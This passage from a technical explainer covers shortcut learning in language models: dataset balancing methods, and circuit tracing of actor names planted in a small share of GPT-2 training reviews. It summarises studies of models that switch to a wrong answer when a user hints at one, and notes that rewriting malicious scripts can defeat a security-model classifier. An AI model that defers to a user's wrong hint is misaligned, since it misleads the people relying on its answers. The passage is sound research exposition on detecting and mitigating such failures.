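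To counter this, they gave each problem a near-copy with the opposite label. To make a provable problem unprovable, their program usually removes rules or facts until the proof fails. It tries to compensate for each removal, for example with a new rule that has the same conclusion but premises that don't complete the proof. In the other direction, it adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion. The correlations with the label changed as follows:

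| Feature | Original problems | Near-copies | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Mentions of the query | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 |

The near-copies remove the correlation from the combined data mostly by having the opposite correlation to the originals. In a second family of problems, the number of rules had a correlation of 0.416 with the label in the originals, −0.410 in the near-copies and 0.004 in the combined data. Vompa and Tammet warn that a transformer could learn to tell the two kinds of problem apart and apply a different decision rule to each. A model that recognised the near-copies could then use the number of rules to predict the label nearly as well as it could in the originals alone.

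Vompa and Tammet also balanced the data by difficulty. Earlier work had matched unprovable problems by the depth of a backward search from the query, but the number of steps needed to reason forwards from the facts was still skewed towards low values, which gave models a clue to the label. Vompa and Tammet balanced the forward depth instead, keeping 50,000 problems for each combination of depth and label.

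Vompa and Tammet's near-copies doubled the size of the dataset and took about 12 hours to generate on 20 processor cores. The near-copies also made the task harder to learn. A small transformer trained from scratch to answer directly scored 87.9% on problems like its training data, but only 55.7% when the near-copies were added. They suggest that such a model depends entirely on the shortcuts and has nothing left to learn from once the shortcuts are gone. In models that also learned to write out proofs step by step, the near-copies raised accuracy on differently structured problems by about 7 points on average.

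### Gender in dementia detection

Confounds are harder to isolate in data about real people. Sex is a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, and men and women may speak differently, so a model that predicts dementia from transcripts could use signs of gender. In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT on two collections of transcripts, one of people describing a picture and the other of health interviews. They compared its performance on men and women using the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1.

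Sheng and colleagues balanced the data by dropping examples from the more common category. After balancing, the gap between the sexes rose from 0.055 to 0.068 on the picture descriptions and fell from 0.152 to 0.102 on the interviews. They conclude that gender confounds the task regardless of how many men and women the dataset contains.

The gaps alone don't show that the model uses gender as a shortcut, because dementia may be harder to detect in one group's speech, and the performance measure also depends on how common dementia is within each group. The result does show that balancing the numbers doesn't guarantee equal performance.

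For a more direct test, Sheng and colleagues vary the ratio

$$\alpha = \frac{P(\text{dementia} \mid \text{female})}{P(\text{dementia} \mid \text{male})}$$

while keeping women and dementia cases at half of the data each. At $\alpha = 3$, 75% of the women and 25% of the men have dementia. The test data have the inverse ratio, so a model that has learned to associate women with dementia will do badly. The totals for each gender and each diagnosis are the same at every $\alpha$, which means that someone who checked only those totals would miss the confound. The counts have to balance within each combination of gender and diagnosis.

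### Five ways to balance 1,000 texts

Suppose an audit of 1,000 film reviews gives these counts:

| | Actor named | Actor not named |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 475 | 25 |
| Negative | 25 | 475 |

The name agrees with the label in 95% of the reviews. There are several ways to break the correlation, and they differ mainly in how many texts they use and how many someone has to write:

| Method | Texts used for training | New writing or editing |
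|---|---|---|
| Subsampling | 100 | none |
| Reweighting | 1,000, equivalent to about 190 | none |
| Randomising the name | 1,000 | names reassigned throughout |
| Adding conflict examples | 1,900 | 900 new texts |
| Counterfactual pairs | 2,000 | 1,000 edited copies |

Subsampling randomly cuts every cell to the size of the smallest, as formally described in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). Here it keeps 25 reviews per cell and discards 900. On MNLI, balancing negation words against all three labels would leave 9,126 of 206,175 examples, about 4%. Idrissi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on data balanced in this way and measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and confound with the lowest accuracy. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 67.6% after ordinary training on the full dataset. On a dataset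 of toxic and non-toxic comments, where the confound was any mention of certain identity groups, it rose from 61.3% to 71.8%. Subsampling fails if a cell is empty or, in practice, if the smallest cell holds too few texts for the model to learn the core feature.

Reweighting keeps every text but changes how much each one counts in training. For label $y$ and surface feature $s$, the weight is

$$w(y,s) = \frac{p(y)\,p(s)}{p(y,s)}.$$

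In the example, $p(y)$ and $p(s)$ are both 0.5. Reviews that follow the correlation get a weight of $0.25/0.475 = 0.526$, and the exceptions get $0.25/0.025 = 10$. Every cell then has a total weight of 250. The *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted texts that would give an average of similar precision, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1000^2}{950 \times 0.526^2 + 50 \times 10^2} \approx 190.$$

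Half of the total weight rests on 50 reviews, so any peculiarity of those 50 has a large influence on the model.

Reweighting has a more serious weakness in models flexible enough to memorise their training data. Once a model classifies every review correctly and confidently, the losses are close to zero, and multiplying them by ten changes little. If training continues long enough, a linear model that can separate the training examples converges to the maximum-margin solution, which doesn't depend on the weights. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* reports an earlier finding that giving the minority group more weight fails in models this flexible, while subsampling the majority works.

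Idrissi and colleagues show that results on reweighting differ because they depend on when training stops. On an artificial task with 1,200 noise features, reweighting worked as well as subsampling if training stopped at the right moment, but accuracy on the worst group declined after that. On the real datasets, where they tuned the stopping point, the two methods performed about equally well. They recommend trying subsampling first because it is faster and less sensitive to settings like the stopping point.

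A more elaborate method, group distributionally robust optimisation, adjusts the weights during training so that the group with the highest loss counts most. It reached 78.0% on the worst group in MNLI, far ahead of either simple method, but had no advantage on the other three datasets.

In all these comparisons, the researchers chose the training settings using a validation set with the confound labelled. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped by about 10 points with subsampling and 16 with ordinary training. If labelling the confound is expensive, the validation set should be labelled first.

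Randomising changes the texts instead of selecting among them. A program gives half of the positive and half of the negative reviews the popular actor's name and the rest another name. This keeps all 1,000 reviews and takes little work, but the program must be able to change the feature without changing the opinion, which is usually possible for names but not for tone or length. The rest of the review must also fit the new name. If a review calls the actor "she" or lists her earlier films, it may contradict the new name, and that inconsistency becomes another surface feature.

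In the two-weight classifier, deleting the name everywhere leaves its weight at the pretrained value, because a weight doesn't change when its input is always zero. If the name instead appears at random, a model that relies on it makes errors, and training on those errors reduces the weight. For models that choose among named options, as in *Deneb-Vritra*, using neutral names doesn't help, but moving the names onto other options does.

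Adding conflict examples fills the small cells with new texts. Complete balance takes 450 more reviews in each cell. Smaller additions can leave the name dominant early in training. In the earlier two-weight example, this happened whenever the name agreed with the label in more than five ninths of the texts. Getting down to that share would take 710 new conflict examples, for a total of 760 against the 950 other texts. The new reviews should also resemble the old ones. If they all come from a different website, a model can learn to reverse the name rule for that site's style and keep it for everything else.

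In a counterfactual pair built for training, a writer changes a review just enough to reverse its label and leaves the rest alone. A positive review of the popular actor's film becomes a negative review of the same film. The 500 reviews that name the actor become 1,000, half of them positive. Every other feature that the writers leave alone is balanced in the same way, including confounds that nobody has noticed, which is the method's main advantage. The method requires 1,000 careful edits. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) cites a finding that such an edit costs about as much as writing a new example.

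### Counterfactual pairs and the features left unedited

The property that removes unnoticed confounds can also remove part of the core feature. Suppose a positive review praises both the plot and the acting, and the writer reverses its label by attacking only the plot. Praise for the acting now appears once with each label. If most writers do this, the model learns to ignore opinions about acting.

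Joshi and He analyse this in a linear model in which the core features together are as informative as the surface features. Let $\mu_r$ be the average position of the positive examples along the core features, scaled so that $\lVert\mu_r\rVert = 1$, and let $\mu_{r1}$ be the part of it that the edits change. Training on the pairs gives a larger error than training on the original data alone whenever

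$$\lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.77.$$

In this setting the edits have to cover more than about three quarters of the core features' strength before they do any good.

Their experiments on natural language inference show a similar pattern. They grouped existing edits by type, such as inserting words or changing a quantity, and trained RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edits of one type. Training on insertions gave 79.3% accuracy on other insertions but 55.0% on edits that involved negation. Training on the same number of ordinary examples gave 69.3% on the negation edits. Broad categories of edits transferred better, and on a question-answering dataset some types even helped with others. Using more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI with the total fixed at 1,400 examples.

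The edits also strengthened the known link between negation words and contradiction. On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, models trained on the pairs scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data.

Counterfactual pairs helped generalisation from SNLI to MNLI only below about 2,000 examples, and a model with stronger pretraining gained nothing from them. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that pairs improved generalisation no more than the same amount of ordinary data and sometimes made models less robust. It still found them valuable as test data.

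*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) uses a language model to produce looser rewrites instead of minimal edits. Sentiment classifiers trained on these rewrites generalised better than those trained on the output of other automatic methods, and in most tests on unfamiliar data they also beat classifiers trained on edits written by crowd workers. These results support the view that the problem is narrow, repetitive edits more than pairing itself, although sentiment may be an easier case than inference.

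Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong independence assumptions, edits remove single-word correlations if about half of them change the label. This rule differs from the arithmetic of pairs because it covers only the edited texts, not the originals and edits together. If every edit reverses the label but leaves names in place, a name that went with positive reviews in the originals goes with negative ones in the edited set, and only the combined set is balanced. Nearly all the significant word correlations disappeared in a set of edited questions where the median rate of label changes was 43%, but they remained in a set of edited film reviews where every edit changed the label.

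### Balanced features, predictive combinations

Balancing each surface feature separately doesn't balance their combinations. Suppose 1,000 reviews vary in whether they name the actor and in whether they are short or long:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Actor named | 250 positive | 250 negative |
| Actor not named | 250 negative | 250 positive |

Half of the reviews that name the actor are positive, and so are half of the short ones. Name and length together determine the label completely, even though each has zero correlation with it. A linear classifier trained on these two features can reach at most 75% accuracy, misclassifying one of the four combinations of name and length. The same pattern is behind Vompa and Tammet's warning, with "original or near-copy" in place of length.

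The remedy is to balance the label within every combination of the listed features, but ten yes-or-no features and two labels produce 2,048 cells, more than the number of reviews. An analyst can instead balance the few strongest features jointly, then retrain the surface-feature classifier on the balanced data. If the classifier still beats chance on held-out texts, some combination of features still predicts the label.

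### Whether balancing can succeed in general

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task, no single word should carry information about the label. Even "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't rely on it alone. By this standard, every correlation between a word and a label is spurious. They accept that using "amazing" makes sense when the goal is to classify reviews accurately, but not when it is to test understanding.

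Collecting more data doesn't remove a confound that comes from annotators' habits. Suppose a person gathering reviews rejects a negative one containing "amazing" with probability $q$ and draws again. If the source is otherwise balanced, positive reviews make up $1/(2-q)$ of those containing the word, or two thirds at $q = 0.5$. A larger sample leaves this share unchanged and only makes it more statistically certain. Using more annotators averages out their individual habits, but not the ones they share.

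*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) extends the argument to combinations of words. In its toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative, so every word appears equally often with both labels. A model can still memorise the four phrases, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

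Pairs of words and longer phrases can correlate spuriously with labels, just as single words can. But combinations of words also carry a text's meaning, so a dataset balanced for every combination up to the length of its longest text contains nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing combinations up to some intermediate length can remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough of the signal.

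They also doubt that such a point would be desirable. When context is missing, people rely on defaults, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy, and models couldn't learn these defaults from a dataset that balances them away. They would rather give models richer context, let them abstain or ask when the context is insufficient, and rely less on large-scale fine-tuning.

These arguments count against trying to build a dataset with no spurious correlations at all, but much less against balancing a specified confound. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. Balancing an actor's name doesn't require balancing every phrase in the reviews, so the opinion in a review still predicts its label. The point about defaults does apply. If the actor chooses good scripts, the name also helps predict the label, and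 a classifier that ignores it will be slightly less accurate on reviews from the same source. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the classifier is for.

### When nobody has recorded the confound

Subsampling and reweighting require a label for the confound in every training example. Several methods are meant to work without these labels, usually by treating examples that are hard for a simple model as likely conflict inputs.

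*Just Train Twice* involves training a model briefly, collecting the examples it misclassifies, and training a second model on data that repeats those examples several times. This makes sense if the first model has learned little besides the shortcut. In tests by Idrissi and colleagues across four datasets, the method averaged 74.1% accuracy on the worst group, against 73.5% for ordinary training. Giving the classes equal weight, which also requires no information about the confound, reached 76.2%. The researchers still used labelled confounds to choose the training settings for every method, so these figures are optimistic for an entirely unknown confound.

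Filtering removes the easy examples from a dataset. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that an earlier method had selected as ambiguous for a model. It had far fewer significant word correlations than a random subset of the same size, and even weak correlations were less common. However, filtering discards whole texts because of one feature. It can nearly eliminate a word such as "nobody", leaving the model few examples from which to learn the word's meaning.

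A filter can also remove only the cues that the filtering model can find. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race between filters and models. The best score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense built by such filtering, was 47% when it was released, and a later model reached 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky take the increase as a sign that stronger models find subtler correlations, but better understanding of the task would also raise scores.

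*Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* addresses hidden confounds through the training objective. In one example, a model treats "Amazon" as a sign of a positive review and fails when reviews from Amazon turn mostly negative. The method assumes a causal model of how the data arise and uses it to separate BERT's representations into a stable part and a part sensitive to such shifts. It outperformed several general-purpose methods on texts with planted correlations.

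Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because when a confound and the intended feature are perfectly correlated, the data can't show which one determines the label. A method without confound labels must assume that the confound is easier to learn, that it has exceptions, or that it changes between sources. An analyst can check the last assumption by collecting a small sample from a different source. If the model is less accurate on that sample, reading the new errors may suggest a feature to audit next, though unfamiliar content can also lower accuracy.

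## Locating the circuit that carries a shortcut

An audit can show that a name predicts the label in the training data, and conflict inputs can show that the model follows the name, but neither shows where in the network the name affects the answer. Eshuijs and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models and traced a shortcut in them from the name in a film review to the predicted label.

### Planting the names

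Their dataset, ActorCorr, is a modified version of a large collection of IMDB film reviews. A program detects the actors' names in each review and turns the review into a template, so that each actor can be replaced with another of the same gender. The researchers kept two sentences of each review, chosen around the detected names. They arbitrarily picked one "Good" actor to insert into some of the positive training reviews and one "Bad" actor to insert into some of the negative ones.

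The training set has 24,862 reviews, half of them positive. The model reads each review in a prompt that offers two labels, A for negative and B for positive. They tested each of about 10,000 other reviews in three versions, with the original actor, the Good actor and the Bad actor. With names planted in 72 training reviews, or about 0.3%, the average accuracy over four training runs was:

| | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
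|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

The conflict inputs are the positive reviews that name the Bad actor and the negative reviews that name the Good actor. Accuracy on these inputs was an average of 33 points lower than on the same reviews with the original names. Since only the name differs between versions, this drop measures how much the model relies on the name.

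When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every conflict input. The effect was significant even at 0.1%, or about 25 reviews. A name that appeared with its label only 80% of the time still lowered accuracy on conflict inputs by at least 4 points.

An audit can easily miss confounds this rare. A classifier that sees only the two names can barely beat 50%, because almost no reviews contain them. Gardner and colleagues' test for single words is more sensitive. If the 72 reviews are split evenly between the actors, each name occurs 36 times, always with the same label, which gives a $z$ of 6, just above the threshold of about 5. With 25 reviews split the same way, $z$ is only about 3.5.

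### Tracing the answer back to the name

In ordinary activation patching, a changed activation affects everything downstream, so the analyst can't tell whether a component acts on the output directly or through other components. *Path patching* removes this ambiguity by passing the changed activation only to the downstream components that the analyst selects. The rest of the network runs as before.

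Eshuijs and colleagues used 200 positive reviews containing the Bad actor. For each, they made a counterfactual copy that replaced the actor's name with a random one of the same gender and number of tokens, so that the two texts lined up token by token. They then worked backwards from the output, starting by patching each component's direct path to it. A few attention heads had most of the effect. The most important was head 11.2 (head 2 in layer 11, the last layer, since the numbering starts at 0), followed by 10.10 and 10.6. No MLP block had a significant direct effect. They call the three heads "Label Heads" because they directly affect the predicted label.

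To see what a Label Head contributes, they used *logit attribution*, which applies the model's final step to the output of a single component. If $z$ is that output, and $W_u[A]$ and $W_u[B]$ are the vectors the model uses to compute the two logits, the component's contribution to the logit difference is

$$LD(z) = z \cdot (W_u[A] - W_u[B]).$$

Head 11.2 paid more attention to the planted name than to random names, and its contribution to the logit difference was also larger.

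The next step was to find out where the Label Heads get their information. An attention head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each token it can attend to. These comparisons set the weights it uses to mix the tokens' *values*, which hold the information. Patching earlier components only through the Label Heads' values showed that most of the effect came from MLP blocks, especially the one in the first layer. Patching through the keys pointed to similar components.

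In the circuit they describe, MLP blocks at the name's position retrieve features associated with that person and add them to the residual stream. The Label Heads attend from the last token to the name, read these features, and write a vector at the last token that favours one label.

To test this account, they ran the model on reviews with a random name but patched in the Bad actor's activations along the path from the first MLP block to the Label Heads and on to the output. On positive reviews, accuracy was 83.1% with the random name, 63.5% with the Bad actor and 72.1% with the patch. By their estimate, the circuit reproduced 57% of the drop. On negative reviews, accuracy rose from 72.2% with the random name to 88.8% with the Bad actor and 83.6% with the patch, which reproduced 69% of the gain.

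The circuit therefore reproduces many of the model's mistakes, as a shortcut circuit should, but it leaves a good part of the effect unexplained. Some of the remainder probably passes through later MLP blocks, which seemed to do similar work to the first but weren't part of the patched path. The test is also easier to pass than the usual faithfulness test, because it leaves the rest of the network running normally instead of ablating it.

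### Premature decisions

Eshuijs and colleagues say that the Label Heads make "premature decisions", because they push the model towards a label before it has processed the complete input. The heads are in the last two layers, after most of the computation, but they act on incomplete evidence. In GPT-2, the vector at each position can draw only on the text up to that point, so the vector at the actor's name can't reflect a complaint later in the review. In addition, the most important MLP block is in the first layer, where a token's vector has taken in little context. The push towards a label is therefore probably much the same whether the review goes on to praise or condemn the film.

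The rest of the review can still overturn a premature decision in this sense, because its evidence also reaches the last token's vector and can outweigh the name. In the main experiment, the models still correctly classified a third of the negative reviews that contained the Good actor.

### Head-based Token Attribution

The same analysis led to a method for detecting shortcuts, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which traces the decisions of attention heads back to individual tokens. It exploits the way a head builds its output. At the last token $T$, the output is a sum over the tokens $i$ that the head reads:

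$$a_T = \sum_i \alpha_{T,i}\, v_i W_O.$$

Here $\alpha_{T,i}$ is the attention weight, $v_i$ is the value vector of token $i$, and $W_O$ is the matrix that converts the head's result into an addition to the residual stream. The logit difference is linear, so it splits into the same parts:

$$LD(a_T) = \sum_i \alpha_{T,i}\, LD(v_i W_O).$$

Each term is one token's contribution to the head's preference for a label. Suppose a head gives 40% of its attention to an actor's surname and 40% to a full stop. If the surname's value has a logit difference of 5 and the full stop's has 0.1, the surname contributes 2.0 and the full stop 0.04. Attention weights alone would make the two tokens look equally important.

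Many other *feature attribution* methods score input tokens by importance, but they often disagree about the same text. Eshuijs and colleagues cite earlier work in which these methods varied in how well they found different kinds of shortcut and were highly sensitive to their settings. They report that HTA detects shortcuts effectively, and that switching off the heads it identifies weakens the shortcut with little effect on the rest of the classification.

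Someone who knows the task has to decide which high-scoring tokens are shortcuts, because HTA may score the word "dreadful" as high as an actor's name. HTA is also less informative about confounds such as length or tone, which don't belong to any particular token. Since attention in earlier layers mixes information between positions, a token's high score can partly reflect the words before it.

### How much of the circuit is inherited

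GPT-2 presumably had to learn from the fine-tuning data that an arbitrarily chosen actor's name meant "negative", but it may have used existing components to carry this association to the output. Before fine-tuning, it already had MLP blocks that retrieve information about names and attention heads that move information to the last token. Path patching only the fine-tuned model can't show which parts of the circuit fine-tuning added.

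In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared circuits at successive stages of fine-tuning. They trained models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters on five kinds of arithmetic problem that the models initially solved poorly. At each stage they scored each edge by its estimated effect on the output and kept the top 5%. Relative to the size of the original circuit, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers changed little.

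These results suggest that fine-tuning mostly rewires existing components. However, a node stays in this kind of circuit as long as at least one of its edges does, so nodes should appear more stable than edges even if the edges change at random. Repeated searches can also return different edges for the same model, as Makou and colleagues found. But random variation can't explain the whole pattern, because the number of changes fell as training went on.

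Some practical evidence also suggests that the edge changes are meaningful. Wang and colleagues used them to choose which layers should get more trainable parameters in LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Accuracy on number sequences was 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they picked the layers at random.

A circuit can closely reproduce a model's behavior even when the model can't do the task. Before fine-tuning, their 1.4-billion-parameter model got only 15.7% of the number sequences right, but its circuits already had faithfulness scores above 80% on most of the tasks. A faithful circuit in the original model therefore doesn't show that the model had the relevant skill or shortcut before fine-tuning.

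Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested inheritance more directly by intervening in models before and after fine-tuning. They studied cues in multiple-choice prompts, such as a user's remark "I think the answer is B" when B is wrong. Because the cues were in the prompts rather than planted as confounds in the fine-tuning data, the study concerns mechanisms that a learned shortcut might use. In three of five models, a set of eight attention heads carried most of the effect of four types of cue. Replacing those heads' outputs with their outputs on the prompt without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cue had changed. The same intervention on random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

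The researchers then copied the original model's query and output weights for the most important heads into the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model still followed cues about as often as before, so fine-tuning hadn't built the behaviour into those weights. This doesn't rule out changes elsewhere, because these heads still received inputs from the rest of the fine-tuned model.

Comparing the models in only one prompt format would have been misleading. Four of the six original models could barely answer questions correctly in the chat format used after fine-tuning, so there were few correct answers for a cue to overturn. In that format, fine-tuning seemed to increase cue-following in four models. When Gupta and colleagues tested the original and fine-tuned versions in plain text, the increase reversed or disappeared in three of those four.

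They also fine-tuned the original Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. The model then followed cues in the chat format at least as much as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads identified in another fine-tuned version of Llama undid 54% to 73% of the changed answers. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model rely on a surface feature that isn't a confound in the fine-tuning data. If a model begins to follow a name after fine-tuning, the analyst still needs a matched training pair to show that the correlation in the data caused this.

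A case closer to the film reviews comes from computer security. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) studied how Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security language model, classified PowerShell scripts as malicious or benign. Certain commands are typical of malicious scripts, but system administrators use them too. Fetterman therefore paired malicious and benign scripts that contained the same suspicious commands, controlling for length, and analysed the 293 pairs in which the model classified both scripts correctly.

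Patching located a route from an attention head in the first layer to a small group of heads in layer 12. Fetterman calls the later part a late-attention route, although layer 12 is in the first half of the model's 32 layers. Intervening on four of the route's heads reduced the average margin in favour of "malicious" from 4.71 to 0.89, a drop of 81%. The intervention changed the predicted label in only 87 of the 293 pairs, so the route has a large effect on average, but the model's answers don't depend on it alone.

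The general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses much the same circuit. The same first-layer head recurred in 14 of the 18 pairs that Fetterman used to search for Llama's circuit, and the later processing again happened in layer 12. In Llama, though, the effect came from more heads, and a different layer-12 head dominated. Security training apparently concentrated an existing circuit and tied it to *indicator tokens*, the commands that typically appear in malicious scripts.

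To measure how the indicator tokens affected classification, Fetterman replaced them with a neutral average. For one family of commands, this lowered Llama's score for "malicious" by 1.60 but raised Foundation-Sec's by 1.13, so the same tokens had opposite effects in the two models. When a classifier relies on such tokens, rewriting a malicious script without changing what it does can defeat the classifier.

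The comparison has two weaknesses. Foundation-Sec was made from the original Llama-3.1-8B by further pretraining on security texts and its own instruction tuning, so neither of the two models compared was trained from the other. Their shared route probably comes from the original Llama, but some of the differences could come from their separate instruction tuning. Fetterman also didn't examine the security training data, so the correlation between the commands and the label in those data is only inferred from the model's behaviour.

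Fine-tuned models don't always rely on circuits inherited from the original model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports attention heads that mattered little in the original model but became critical after further training on mathematics, in which the model wrote out its reasoning. The paper contrasts this with a 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues, in which fine-tuning a model to keep track of objects mainly strengthened existing mechanisms. Training on a few dozen reviews with a planted name seems more likely to add an association to an existing circuit than to build a new circuit, but checking this requires running the candidate circuit in the original model as well.

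### Information that is present but unused

A circuit search tests what affects a model's output. Many analysts start with a probe instead, because it takes less work. A probe can often recover a name, a format or a topic from the model's activations, but that shows only that the information is present.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first representing the reviewer's opinion and the second the actor's name. If the model computes its answer with the weights (1, 0), the name has no effect, but a probe with the weights (0, 1) would still identify the name every time. Pretrained models represent much about their input that a particular task doesn't require, so a successful probe is weak evidence of a shortcut.

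Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, looked for a way to tell harmful shortcut information from harmless. He fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on data containing three shortcuts. He planted two of them in SST-2, a dataset of short film-review passages labelled by sentiment. In one, negative passages were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive passages began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third was the word-overlap confound that occurs naturally in MNLI.

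Singh varied the *shortcut ratio*, the share of training examples that carried the shortcut, up to 99%. For SST-2, the remaining examples were unaltered. He then compared accuracy on test data in which the shortcut always agreed with the label and on data without that correlation. At a ratio of 99%, the gaps in percentage points were:

| Shortcut | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 51 | 39 |
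| Speaker prefix | 30 | 15 |
| Word overlap | 15 | 11 |

When capital letters were the shortcut, Llama's accuracy on unaltered passages fell from 93.2% with no shortcut in training to 49.0% at the 99% shortcut level. At the 90% level, the gap between the two tests was already 14 points for Llama and 17 for Gemma.

During training, Singh fitted two probes in every layer, one for the task label and one for the shortcut. If $w_c$ and $w_s$ are their weight vectors, his measure of "entanglement" is

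$$\lvert \cos(w_c, w_s) \rvert = \frac{\lvert w_c \cdot w_s \rvert}{\lVert w_c \rVert\, \lVert w_s \rVert}.$$

The alignment between the shortcut's direction and the task's direction is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. In one set of runs, it ended at 0.28 for Llama and 0.23 for Gemma when the shortcut was capital letters, but below 0.01 for both models when it was the speaker prefix. Probes could still identify the prefix almost perfectly. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction becomes aligned with the task's, and that being easy to decode isn't enough.

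The second half of that conclusion is sound, but the angle is a doubtful test of whether a model uses the information. In the two-weight classifier for film reviews, opinion and name were perpendicular inputs, and the model still relied on the name because it gave weight to both. Singh's results have the same problem. Llama evidently used the speaker prefix, since its gap with the prefix was 30 points, twice its gap with word overlap. Yet in his plots of the training runs, Llama's entanglement was about the same for both shortcuts, roughly 0.1 to 0.15.

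The test data may explain part of the difference between the capitals and prefix results. SST-2 is usually distributed in lower case, which the capitals rule associates with the positive label. A model that had learned this rule would therefore label every unaltered passage positive and score about 50%, close to Llama's 49.0%. In the prefix experiment, an unaltered passage has no prefix, so the prefix rule doesn't favor either label.

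The best evidence that the angle matters comes from an intervention by Singh, who penalized entanglement during training. For the capitals and word-overlap shortcuts, this improved accuracy when the shortcut was absent, but for the prefix shortcut it did not. The reported gain is exactly 10.0 points in all four successful comparisons, which is unusual, so independent replication would be useful.

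To show that a model uses information, an analyst has to intervene on the model, as the actor-name study did with path patching. Probes are still useful for deciding where to look, but a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because linear probes can miss information stored in a nonlinear form.

### Planted and unknown confounds

Eshuijs and colleagues planted the confound themselves, so they could vary it freely and calculate how much of its effect their circuit reproduced. They showed that, in these GPT-2 models, a large part of the name's effect passes from early MLP blocks through a few late attention heads.

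Because the counterfactual pairs differed only in the name, they don't establish that the Label Heads process only names. The same heads may also carry the reviewer's opinion to the output.

When the confound is unknown, the analyst first has to guess which property to vary. HTA can help by listing the tokens that influence the late heads, and a listed token unrelated to the task is a good candidate. This works best when the confound is a distinct word, like an actor's name. A confound such as a website's house style is spread over the whole text and may not stand out at any token. A clean counterfactual pair is also hard to build for such a confound, because rewriting the text in another style is likely to change its length and the strength of its opinion as well.

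Natural confounds are also correlated with other features. A real actor who appears mostly in well-reviewed films may also appear mostly in one genre, and the model may have learned to rely on the genre instead. Swapping only the name would then have little effect, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that there is no shortcut. Option names, as in *Deneb-Vritra*, are easier to test because they are in a separate field that can be changed on its own.

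The model may also have associated a famous actor with praise before fine-tuning. In that case, finding the name's circuit in the fine-tuned model doesn't show that the fine-tuning data caused it. The arbitrary choice of actors in ActorCorr made this unlikely, and the neutral names provided a baseline. For a natural confound, the analyst has to measure the name's effect in the original model too, in a prompt format the original model can handle.

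## Comparing models trained on confounded and balanced data

An analyst can test whether a correlation in the fine-tuning data made a film-review model rely on an actor's name by fine-tuning the same base model twice with the same recipe, once with the correlation and once without it. Comparing this matched training pair's answers to conflict inputs shows how much of the name's influence comes from the correlation, and comparing the two models' internals can show what balancing the data changed.

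### What the two models must share

Randomising which reviews contain the actor's name gives the cleanest comparison between the confounded and balanced datasets. In the earlier example of 1,000 reviews, both then contain the same reviews in the same order, with the name in 500 of them, and differ only in how the name relates to the label.

Other balancing methods change more than the confound. Subsampling cuts the 1,000 reviews to 100, so any difference between the models could come from the amount of data. The analyst can fix this by cutting the confounded dataset to 100 reviews as well, 95 that follow the correlation and 5 that break it. If the analyst balances by adding conflict examples, the confounded dataset needs the same number of extra ordinary reviews. If the sizes still differ, the analyst can match the number of passes through the data or the number of weight updates, but not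 both.

The training recipe includes the learning rate, the batch size, the stopping rule and the choice of which weights to train. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports that a model with little relevant ability from pretraining learned the intended task only if the learning rate was high enough and the spurious correlation was imperfect. Gupta and colleagues compared two assistants that different developers had made from the same Llama base model. A hint towards a wrong answer raised that answer's probability by about 0.15 less in one assistant than in the other, although nobody had set out to vary how the models respond to hints.

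Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, used an especially strict design for image classifiers. They trained two networks side by side from identical initial weights. At every step, one network received a batch of clean images, and the other received the same images with an added surface feature, such as a small digit in the corner, that usually matched the label.

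### Why one pair is not enough

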